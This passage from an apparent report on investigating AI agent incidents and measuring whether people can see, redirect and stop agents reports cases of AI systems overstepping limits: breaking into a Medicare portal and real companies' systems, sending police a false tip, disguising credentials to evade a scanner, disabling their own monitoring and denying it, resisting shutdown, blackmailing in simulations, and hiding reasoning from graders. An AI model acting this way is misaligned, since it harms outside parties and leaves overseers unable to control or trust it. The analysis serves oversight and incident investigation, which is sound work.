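Stix and colleagues wrote this for people planning a deployment, but an investigator can ask the same questions about a deployment that went wrong. The operator's instructions need a separate entry because they can be narrower than the permission settings. For example, an operator might let an agent send email but tell it not to contact a particular client.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) contains a case to try this on. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. One page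 was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model filled in and sent the form, saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street in question, although the page contained no description.

The agent was meant to practise on web pages, but it did so on the live web, which includes forms that police officers read. This made the task riskier than it sounded. The agent could send forms as well as fill them in, and it's doubtful that every practice task needed that. A Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026) reports Anthropic's view that some of its failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the allowed actions and the limits on network use.

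Whether the tip violated the literal instructions depends on whether a false witness statement counts as "destructive". Either way, the tip was unsanctioned, because nobody at Anthropic would plausibly have approved it. It is less clear whether the model understood that real police would receive it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification went to spam, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until the company found it in its logs on 28 September.

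### Would the operator have agreed?

An investigator should start by collecting three kinds of record, all as they stood during the episode:

- everything the model read, including standing instructions, the user's messages, summaries of earlier history, and any files or web pages it opened
- the permission settings for each tool, and whether the harness enforced them or only stated them
- the log of what the agent did, with times

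If the prompts are missing, the honest entry is "authorisation unknown".

The written scope will rarely mention the exact action, so the next question is whether the operator would have agreed if the agent had asked first. Operators' answers after the event are unreliable, because they may approve an action only because they liked the result, or disown one they would have allowed because the result embarrassed them. What they approved or refused in similar cases before is better evidence.

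The question should also cover the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI's long-running model once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential to get past. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when no one would have approved the outcome. An operator who agreed to "run this script" twenty times hasn't necessarily agreed to what the twenty scripts did together.

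In the Australian Medicare case, the operator's agreement wouldn't have been enough to authorise what the agent did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later wrote that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions through its public reporting page. OpenAI said the model had also read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

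If the agent had asked OpenAI's staff for permission to run its own commands on a government server, they would presumably have refused. Even if they had agreed, the action would still have been unauthorised, because the server belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. An operator can pass on only the authority it has, so an investigator also needs to check whether the owner of the affected system consented.

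Reporting on the breach gives the agent's task only in outline, so the limits OpenAI set aren't known. It is also unclear what the agent accessed. Information Age writes that it retrieved non-public data, while OpenAI's email mentions program files and settings, and reports no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records or personal information. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes a similar assurance from the prime minister, qualified with "at this stage". In September, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

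### What the agent wrote at the time

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes shows that the model had recognised a limit. OpenAI's model wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was disguising the credential to get round the scanner. IST describes a similar case in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security exercise, reasoned that a step would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and was "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that the environment was staged, and went ahead.

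Such passages are strong evidence that the model was aware of the relevant limit, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it was unaware. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model which knows it is breaking a rule writes this down 60% of the time, and that a model which doesn't know writes something similar 1% of the time. An admission then multiplies the odds of a knowing breach by 60, while the absence of one multiplies them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. If knowing models write it down only 10% of the time, the absence of an admission multiplies the odds by about 0.91, which barely changes them.

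The second set of figures may be becoming more realistic. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its written reasoning, according to the model card, as quoted by The Stack. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which a model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but left that out of its written notes.

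An agent's own account of what it did deserves even less trust. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then denied having done so. The logs contradicted the denial, but they don't show whether the agent was concealing something or wrongly reconstructing what it had done. Both cases arose during routine coding tasks, according to Zorz's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

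### Four explanations of an overstep

Once it's clear that an agent overstepped, the reason matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Change that should prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake from lack of knowledge | The agent lacked a fact that would have ruled the action out, and stopped when it learned it | Supply the fact |
| Ambiguous instruction | Careful people read the instruction in different ways | Reword the instruction |
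| An outsider's planted instruction | The action follows text that the agent read from someone with no authority over it | Remove the text, or stop it reaching the agent |
| Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | The agent had recognised the limit and worked round it, tried one route after another, or hid what it did | Retrain the model, or enforce the limit outside it |

Rerunning the task with one thing changed can test the last column, but a single run in which the agent doesn't overstep proves little. OpenAI warns that its replays don't always reproduce the original action, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the environment. If an agent oversteps in 30% of runs and the change has no effect, five clean runs in a row will still happen about 17% of the time (0.7^5).

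An agent's behaviour after it learns that it was mistaken shows whether the cause was the mistake or a wrong goal. In evaluations earlier in 2026, Anthropic's prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and three models attacked real systems. TechSpot reports that an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was unrelated to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was probably real. Ignorance can explain what the research model did before it stopped, but it can't explain why Opus continued.

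Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it explained away evidence that the environment was real, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. A false belief is a poor excuse when the agent formed it by dismissing evidence that got in the way of the task, so an investigator should look at how the agent reached that belief.

With the pull request, the model followed ordinary rules that the contest's organisers had written for human entrants, over its operator's order. This resembles obeying a planted instruction, although nobody planted one. The same weakness let a stranger's document direct the agent Ash. But no contest rule required the model to break out of a sandbox, and the hour it spent doing so suggests that it also had a wrong goal.

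Ambiguity probably explains part of the police tip, since the instructions didn't mention forms. Lack of knowledge could also explain it, because a model that mistook the page for practice material might fill in a form with invented details, as people do when testing a website. Repeating the task with a plain statement that real people read submitted forms would help to separate the two explanations.

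The obvious test for the monitoring cases is to repeat the instructions with an added sentence saying that the monitoring is off limits. If an agent still weakened the monitoring, ambiguous instructions would not explain its behaviour.

The Medicare breach is the most likely of the four to be competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The agent moved to a new target after failing at the first. It also created a test file on a server, which does nothing for research into medical spending but is what someone would do to find out how much control they had gained. This is an inference from the agent's actions, and seeing its reasoning could change that conclusion.

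### When the agent gets better at its job

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge because it checks more and is more likely to notice that a supposed simulation contains real customers. It may also handle vague instructions better. None of this helps if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because the same skill makes it better at getting past obstacles. OpenAI's earlier models had also run into the sandbox when they tried to open the pull request, but they failed to find a way out and gave up.

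Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026) that this kind of behaviour "scales with competence", but that is too strong as a general rule. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a destructive-action rate of 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview in one set of trials, compared with 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra is more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions.

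But a model can try to get around its limits less often and still succeed more often. Suppose an older model tries in 20% of the runs where something blocks it, and 1% of its attempts work. It gets past the block in 0.2% of those runs. If a newer model tries in only 5% of such runs but half its attempts work, it succeeds in 2.5% of them, more than twelve times as often. Operators should therefore track attempts and successes separately, since better training can reduce attempts and stronger barriers can reduce successes.

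### "It did what we asked"

Mogull also makes the best case against calling such actions unsanctioned. He says that when agents broke into Hugging Face, the model was doing exactly what people had asked, which was to do as well as possible on a test. With the safeguards off and enough capability, he argues, telling the model to solve the test was the same as telling it to steal the answers from another company.

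An instruction to meet an objective is different from an instruction to meet it by any means, even if following either would earn the same score. A client who asks an accountant for the lowest possible tax bill may not rule out forgery, but an accountant who forged documents couldn't use that omission as a defence. Ordinary requests carry limits that the person making them takes for granted, such as staying out of other people's computers and not lying to the police. An agent that meets the literal objective by crossing one of those limits has done something its operator didn't ask for.

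An operator who gave careless instructions could abuse this reply by claiming implied limits after something had gone wrong. An investigator should accept an implied limit only if it has a basis that existed before the episode, such as a law, someone else's rights over a system, or a rule the operator had already published or enforced. Breaking into the Medicare portal and sending police an invented sighting both cross limits of that kind. A preference nobody had expressed, such as for a different charting program, doesn't qualify.

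Mogull's argument is more convincing as an explanation of how such behaviour arises, because training that rewards only the score teaches a model to disregard limits the score leaves out. But it doesn't fit every case. OpenAI's model was explicitly told to post only to Slack, so we can see that it disobeyed without appealing to implied limits. In the case of the police tip, Anthropic's instructions were incomplete and the model acted without authorisation, and an investigator should record both.

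## Testing whether people could see, redirect and stop the agent

Anthropic found the false police tip in its logs 72 days after Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it. Even a reliable off switch would not have helped during that time, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

To oversee an agent, people must at least be able to see what it is doing, redirect it and stop it. Seeing corresponds to the sensing in Chin and colleagues' control loop, while redirecting and stopping are ways of intervening. Each ability needs its own test because one can fail while the others work. The mailbox owner, for example, could see what the agent was doing and eventually stop it, but couldn't redirect it.

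### What to measure

| Ability | Measures | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Share of the agent's actions that a person or monitoring system examined; time from the first unsanctioned action until somebody noticed; share of the agent's known effects that appear in the log | An outsider reports the problem first; the log has gaps; the agent's account contradicts the log |
| Redirecting | Share of corrections that the agent followed for the rest of the task | The agent agrees and carries on as before; it obeys until the harness summarises the history |
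| Stopping | Time from the halt order to the last action; share of halt orders that worked | People have to repeat the order or find another method; programs that the agent started keep running |

The less of an agent's activity people observe, the longer a problem is likely to go unnoticed. Suppose an overseer examines a random 5% of an agent's actions and always recognises an unsanctioned one. On average, the first one they catch will be the agent's twentieth unsanctioned action. If they recognise only half of the unsanctioned actions they examine, it will be the fortieth.

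Random gaps in monitoring are better than fixed ones. A company that monitors 95% of its agents' runs and never looks at the other 5% won't notice a problem there, however long it waits. In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in a leading AI company's monitoring of its own agents.

An investigator can check the harness's log against one that the agent couldn't alter. If the mail provider's records show 50 sent messages and the harness's log shows 46, the log is 92% complete, and the investigator should start with the missing four. Even a good log doesn't help much if people read it only afterwards. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for catching failures as they happen, since an agent's actions cause harm directly.

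An investigator can easily count how many corrections an agent followed. Yue's mailbox agent, for instance, followed neither of her two corrections. The investigator should also check whether the agent kept following a correction, since the next summary of its context may omit it.

People may need to redirect an agent even when they can switch it off. If an agent is halfway through moving a customer database, an abrupt halt may leave half the records in each place. It would be better to tell the agent to finish the current table and then stop, provided it follows the instruction.

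A halt is complete only when the agent's last effect has ended, including any background scripts like the ones Ash started.

### Three hours and 35 seconds

If an agent acts at a steady rate, the damage it can do depends on this sum:

actions before it stops = (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt) / time per action

Suppose an agent acts every 20 seconds, and someone notices after three hours that it has been doing something it shouldn't from the start. By then it has taken 540 actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The agent would take one or two more actions in that time.

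| Case | Actions before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Noticed after three hours, halted in 35 seconds | About 542 |
| Noticed after three hours, halted instantly | 540 |
| Noticed after 90 minutes, halted in 35 seconds | About 272 |
| Noticed after five minutes, halted in 35 seconds | About 17 |

Noticing the problem in half the time would prevent 270 actions, while a perfect off switch would prevent two at most. In the table, decisions take no time. If people discuss the problem for ten minutes first, the agent takes another 30 actions, far more than it takes while being halted.

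OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system, likewise starts the 35-second count at the decision to intervene. The system covers all the company's research workloads that run models, and its designers built it to stop model output even if the system itself goes down. But stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily end a program that an agent has already started elsewhere. The 35-second figure also doesn't cover agents that customers run on their own computers.

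Noticing isn't always the slow part. In the mailbox example, most of the deletions came after the owner's first order to stop.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a real case of this kind at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. The agent had been getting answers for about 12 minutes when an alert went off, and it took someone on staff three more minutes to acknowledge the alert. An automatic stop should have ended the run at that point, but it didn't work, and staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

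If that agent had acted every 20 seconds (its real rate may have been quite different), it would have taken 36 actions before the alert and about 450 after it. OpenAI could see the problem but was slow to end it. An investigator would want to know how much of the delay passed while staff believed the automatic stop had worked.

The usual advice to focus on noticing problems sooner therefore depends on having a tested off switch, which may be hard to arrange for the largest systems. Stan reports that experts doubt a single switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres designed to avoid single points of failure, and the developer may not control all of them.

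Counting actions is also a crude way to measure harm. An agent can read 540 files without hurting anyone and then send one email that nobody can take back. If a single action could do serious harm, even a fast alert comes too late, so the operator needs to require approval beforehand. Approval only helps if the person giving it is paying attention.

### When a person is in the loop but not watching

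Giving a person the job of supervising an agent, with a screen and a button, provides only nominal oversight. Oversight is effective when that person would probably notice a problem and could do something about it. Organisation charts and policies are evidence only of nominal oversight.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example asks for approval before each action, and the overseer receives 180 requests an hour. If it takes a minute to understand one properly, they can examine 60 and must either approve the other 120 unread or make the agent wait. If they approve them unread, the records will still show that a person approved every action.

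Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes this worse over time. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop looking closely at what they approve, and they take shortcuts. For instance, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

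Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they're least prepared when they most need to step in. Their slogan for this is "oversight degrades the overseer." They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth explanations that discourage people from checking.

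This position paper relies on other people's studies, which support some parts of its argument better than others. Developers who use coding agents already report losing touch with the code they are supposed to review, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and from older kinds of automation. One cited study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, a very different task from supervising an agent. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

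Some people expect users to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a person using a search engine evaluates the results it returns, whereas a person overseeing an agent is supposed to authorise its actions while a long plan is under way. They're right that this is harder, though people may still get better at it.

An organisation can measure whether its overseers are still effective. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are all ambiguous, because a reviewer might reasonably speed up when an agent has improved.

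Another of their suggestions, planting known errors in the agent's output, gives clearer evidence. Suppose a reviewer who normally catches 90% of planted errors catches only three in a batch of ten. The chance of a result that low by luck alone is about 1 in 100,000, so their attention has almost certainly declined. Catching seven would be weak evidence of a decline, because a reviewer who still catches 90% will get seven or fewer about 7% of the time. The planted errors must be harmless if the reviewer misses them.

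Such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and managers could misuse the results. The paper also recommends changes to the job, including breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. Having the agent finish a sensible unit of work and submit it for review as a whole would also reduce those 180 requests an hour. But this would delay the review, so it suits work that people can undo.

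An investigator who arrives after an episode can no longer plant errors to test whether the approver would catch them, but the approval records usually have times on them. If someone approved 40 commands in two minutes, they had an average of three seconds for each.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have also asked what makes human control genuine. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology addressed the question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), after campaigners and governments had argued about how much control people should keep over autonomous weapons. They proposed two conditions:

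- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

On this account, having somebody approve each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The person clicking through 180 requests an hour may not understand what the agent can do, and if nobody else does either, the tracing condition is not met. An agent that works alone overnight could satisfy both conditions if it responds properly to people's reasons and someone who understands it has accepted responsibility for its work.

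Yue's agent plausibly met the tracing condition, because she knew what it could do and blamed herself for the result. It failed the tracking condition, because its behaviour stopped responding to her wish to decide which emails to lose.

Tracking concerns how often people should have to intervene, which the three abilities leave out because they measure only how well people can. If an owner has to interrupt an agent every few minutes to prevent a disaster, and every interruption works, the owner can see, redirect and stop it, but most people would still hesitate to say that it was properly under control.

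Whether an agent tracks people's reasons is harder to measure, partly because people disagree about whose reasons are relevant. An agent that maximises a shop's sales might track the manager's reasons and ignore the customers'. An investigator can still test for tracking in a copy of the agent's environment by changing a fact that ought to change the agent's behaviour. For example, the investigator could add a note to the mailbox about a court order requiring the owner to keep all correspondence with a supplier. An agent that tracks the owner's reasons should then stop suggesting those messages for deletion.

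### Containing an agent is not controlling it

After agents reached real systems during evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI companies hurried to strengthen the barriers around the agents. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what agents can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see.

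Containment limits what an agent can reach, while control lets people direct what it does within those limits. An agent that ignores every instruction inside a sealed sandbox is contained but not controlled. An assistant with access to its owner's bank account is hardly contained, but it is under control as long as it keeps following instructions.

Companies often need both containment and control, since few agents are useful when fully contained. An operator who lets an agent send email or change a live website has given up some containment and must rely more on noticing and correcting mistakes. Containment can also make a lack of control harder to notice, because an agent that keeps trying to get out of its sandbox causes no visible trouble until it succeeds.

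Containment can work without monitoring, so Verma's claim that people can't contain what they can't see is too strong if taken literally. But without monitoring, nobody would know whether the containment had worked. In the September case, OpenAI's engineers had missed a gap in the network filtering, and OpenAI found out quickly because of an alert.

*Something Mysterious Is Happening*, also from the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes or return the system to a safe state. An agent may stop promptly after changing passwords or deleting backups, so an investigator should also record how long it took to restore the system.

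### The shutdown experiments of 2025

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. It gave each model some simple maths problems and asked it to allow a shutdown if one came. After the third problem, the model received a warning that requesting the next one would shut down the machine. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that three OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown anyway: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time.

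A hundred runs is enough to show that the behaviour exists, but not to show that a model is free of it. A model that interferes in 3% of runs has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 runs without interfering.

Many readers took the results as a sign that models want to survive. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had said which came first. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions:

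| What the model had been told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the team counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early. Palisade had counted only successful interference. With the clearest instructions, Gemini also complied in every run when the team told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs under the same instructions. When the shutdown request came after the models had finished their problems, all three always complied, which is hard to explain if they were trying to survive.

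Some readers weren't satisfied. One compared the test to a quiz in which someone tells you to let them take your pen if they try. Few people would find that ambiguous enough to hide the pen. Someone replying for the team suggested that an escape room was a better comparison, because Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the failures without advance warning and in 89% of the failures with advance warning, which were rarer.

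Another commenter argued that people should worry about reasoning like "I must stay on to finish this", whether or not the model values its own existence. The clearer instructions suppressed one result of that reasoning, and an operator can't list all the others in advance. The DeepMind researchers largely accepted the practical point and called clearer instructions a "sticking plaster". They thought the experiment showed a risk of accidents more than a model with its own agenda.

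The reply succeeds as an argument against a survival drive in these tests, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who needs the agent to stop whatever its reasons are. An operator would have to think of the right sentence beforehand and hope it was still in the model's context when needed.

Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions reduced interference but did not end it. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's improved wording and agreed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. Palisade's researchers then extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They recorded interference by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, though models differed greatly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that most of the interference came from Grok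 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

The models in the larger study were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system message, where developers usually put their most important rules. Chen had found that rules in the system message were the ones that survived when a harness summarised the history. So putting a stop rule there may keep it from being lost but make a model less likely to follow it, at least for the models of 2025.

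### Asking a model to stop and making it stop

Newer models mostly stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of coding tasks and observed what each of seven models did next. The models could check whether the request came from their authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions.

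Individual models differed widely from those averages. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, failed to comply in 11.7% of the command-line tests, while Anthropic's Fable 5 complied in all of them. Models sometimes continued working after confirming that the request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 checked a shutdown request and then postponed shutting down because its work was finished but not yet submitted. When a request mentioned that the budget was running out, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry.

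The models complied much more often when they could check who sent the request. In an earlier version of the test, where they could not check, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of the command-line tests and Qwen in 47.5%. In 77% of the failures in that version, the model carried on with the task without refusing, so an overseer who waits for an agent to object would miss most of them.

Training a model to obey every stop message would let anyone stop it. Biyani and colleagues also put stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response was to ignore these requests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. The models that were easiest for their operators to stop also tended to be the easiest for strangers to stop.

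*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that even a firm instruction is only one of the influences on what a model does. Whether people can halt an agent therefore also depends on what the harness is permitted to do and who controls those permissions.

The operator needs a way to stop the agent that works regardless of what the model writes. This usually means ending the harness, revoking the agent's credentials and ending any programs it has started. If the agent is in the middle of something delicate and there is time, it is still worth asking it to stop first. Investigators should record separately how the agent responded to the request and how long the enforced stop took.

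## Telling a supervised experiment from a real loss of oversight

A carmaker that drives a car into a concrete wall to see how it crumples hasn't lost control of the car. If the brakes fail on the way and the car rolls through the fence onto a public road, the carmaker has lost control, even though it was running a crash test. The 2025 shutdown experiments stayed within their test environments, but several cybersecurity tests in 2026 did not. The organisations that ran those tests could truthfully call them evaluations, but an investigator can't tell from that label whether anyone was supervising.

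### Four questions about a test

- Did the researchers set out to elicit the behaviour? If they did, they probably prepared for it, but they also built a situation likely to produce it, so it says less about ordinary use. If they were measuring something else, they may have had no plan for containing what happened.
- Did the boundary they relied on hold? The boundary might be a sealed network, a set of fake targets, or simply trust that the agent will stick to its task. The investigator has to name it, because a sandbox can hold while some other boundary fails.
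- Did overseers know at the time, and could they have stopped it? Finding the behaviour in a log three months later isn't supervision.
- Did effects reach people who had not agreed to take part? Researchers can accept a risk for themselves but not for strangers, who don't even know that they should be looking for damage.

A test stops being a supervised experiment when its boundary fails and the people in charge don't know. That can happen before any outsider is affected, for instance if an agent escapes into its developer's own network. Researchers who watch an agent attack a stranger and let it continue still have oversight, but what they are doing is worse than losing it.

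The answers can change during a run, so an investigator should record when each one changed.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which a model handled email for a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, notes that agents based on 16 leading models took part in blackmail or corporate espionage in these simulations.

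This was a supervised experiment from start to finish. The researchers designed the scenario to see whether a model would do harm, the executive didn't exist, and the emails weren't delivered to anyone.

The usual criticism is that the choice was contrived. Uuk and colleagues point out that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so it may have been solving a puzzle rather than trying to survive. Some models reasoned about their value to the company, not their own interests. The models may also have been role-playing.

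Anthropic's researchers noted that an artificial setting could also make their figures too low. A model that suspects a test may behave better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. Those runs may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its situation is imperfect evidence of what it has inferred.

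The complaint is a valid objection to using the 96% to estimate how often office assistants will blackmail people. The result is still meaningful, because an agent forced to choose between failing at a task and blackmailing someone can acceptably choose to fail.

### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues applied this kind of criticism systematically to the 19 studies in their review. They looked at eight properties that writers on loss of control consider necessary for an AI system to escape human control. Three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to other settings. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient".

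A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautionary scores made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the evidence pointed, and mostly reasonable scores replaced "weakly" with "highly". The researchers then combined the studies of each property:

| Property | Studies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
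| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative, because the studies disagreed |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a wrong goal that fitted the training | 1 | Weakly plausible |

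The numbers add up to 25 because some studies covered several properties. The blackmail study, for example, counted towards agency, self-preservation and deception.

Uuk and colleagues summarise this table by calling loss of control "weakly plausible", since no property got a stronger judgement in favour. They didn't calculate an overall figure because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine, or knows whether all eight together would be enough for loss of control.

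"Weakly plausible" describes how strong the evidence for a property is, not how often the property appears, so it is a mistake to read it as "unlikely" or as a 30% chance. In one of the reward-hacking studies, models that had trained on increasingly easy-to-cheat tasks later rewrote their own reward in less than 1% of trials. Better experiments could raise the judgement to "highly plausible" even if that rate stayed below 1%.

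The review's researchers acknowledge some weaknesses. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. More generous scoring by the raters could change the judgement on situational awareness to "weakly plausible". The models it covers date from mid-2025 or earlier, before the 2026 incidents in which models repeatedly debated in writing whether they were in a test.

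Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties could show that its results carry over to real use, since researchers can't let a model attack strangers to find out whether it would. In 2026, some researchers unintentionally let this happen.

### No internet, according to the prompt

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

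All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

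The remaining run, by Claude Mythos 5, shows most clearly how an experiment can turn into something else. Anthropic (2026) later published a detailed analysis of it, which numbers the model's actions up to 1,881:

| Actions | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it had found during the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software |
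| 85–300 | Tried one email provider after another, because PyPI requires an email address |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number to register an email account, and briefly for money to pay for one |
| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database |
| 1,685–1,881 | Prepared another malicious package |

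For roughly the first 30 actions, this was the supervised exercise Anthropic thought it was running, apart from the open connection. After that, the model was outside the boundary and nobody knew. By action 85 it was trying to open accounts with companies that had not agreed to take part, and by action 1,450 its code was running on strangers' machines. PyPI's own security systems removed the package within about an hour. The run ended because the session timed out, not because a person stopped it.

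Anthropic could have stopped any of these runs if it had known about them. It found all three incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

The search had also missed an incident. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found that another set of runs had had internet access, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That makes a fifth such incident less likely, but the wider search came about seven months after the January attack.

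### When the internet was left on deliberately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran seven models through cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks, 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (A later commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology gives 15 of 17 for Mythos 5, which doesn't match AISI's own count.)

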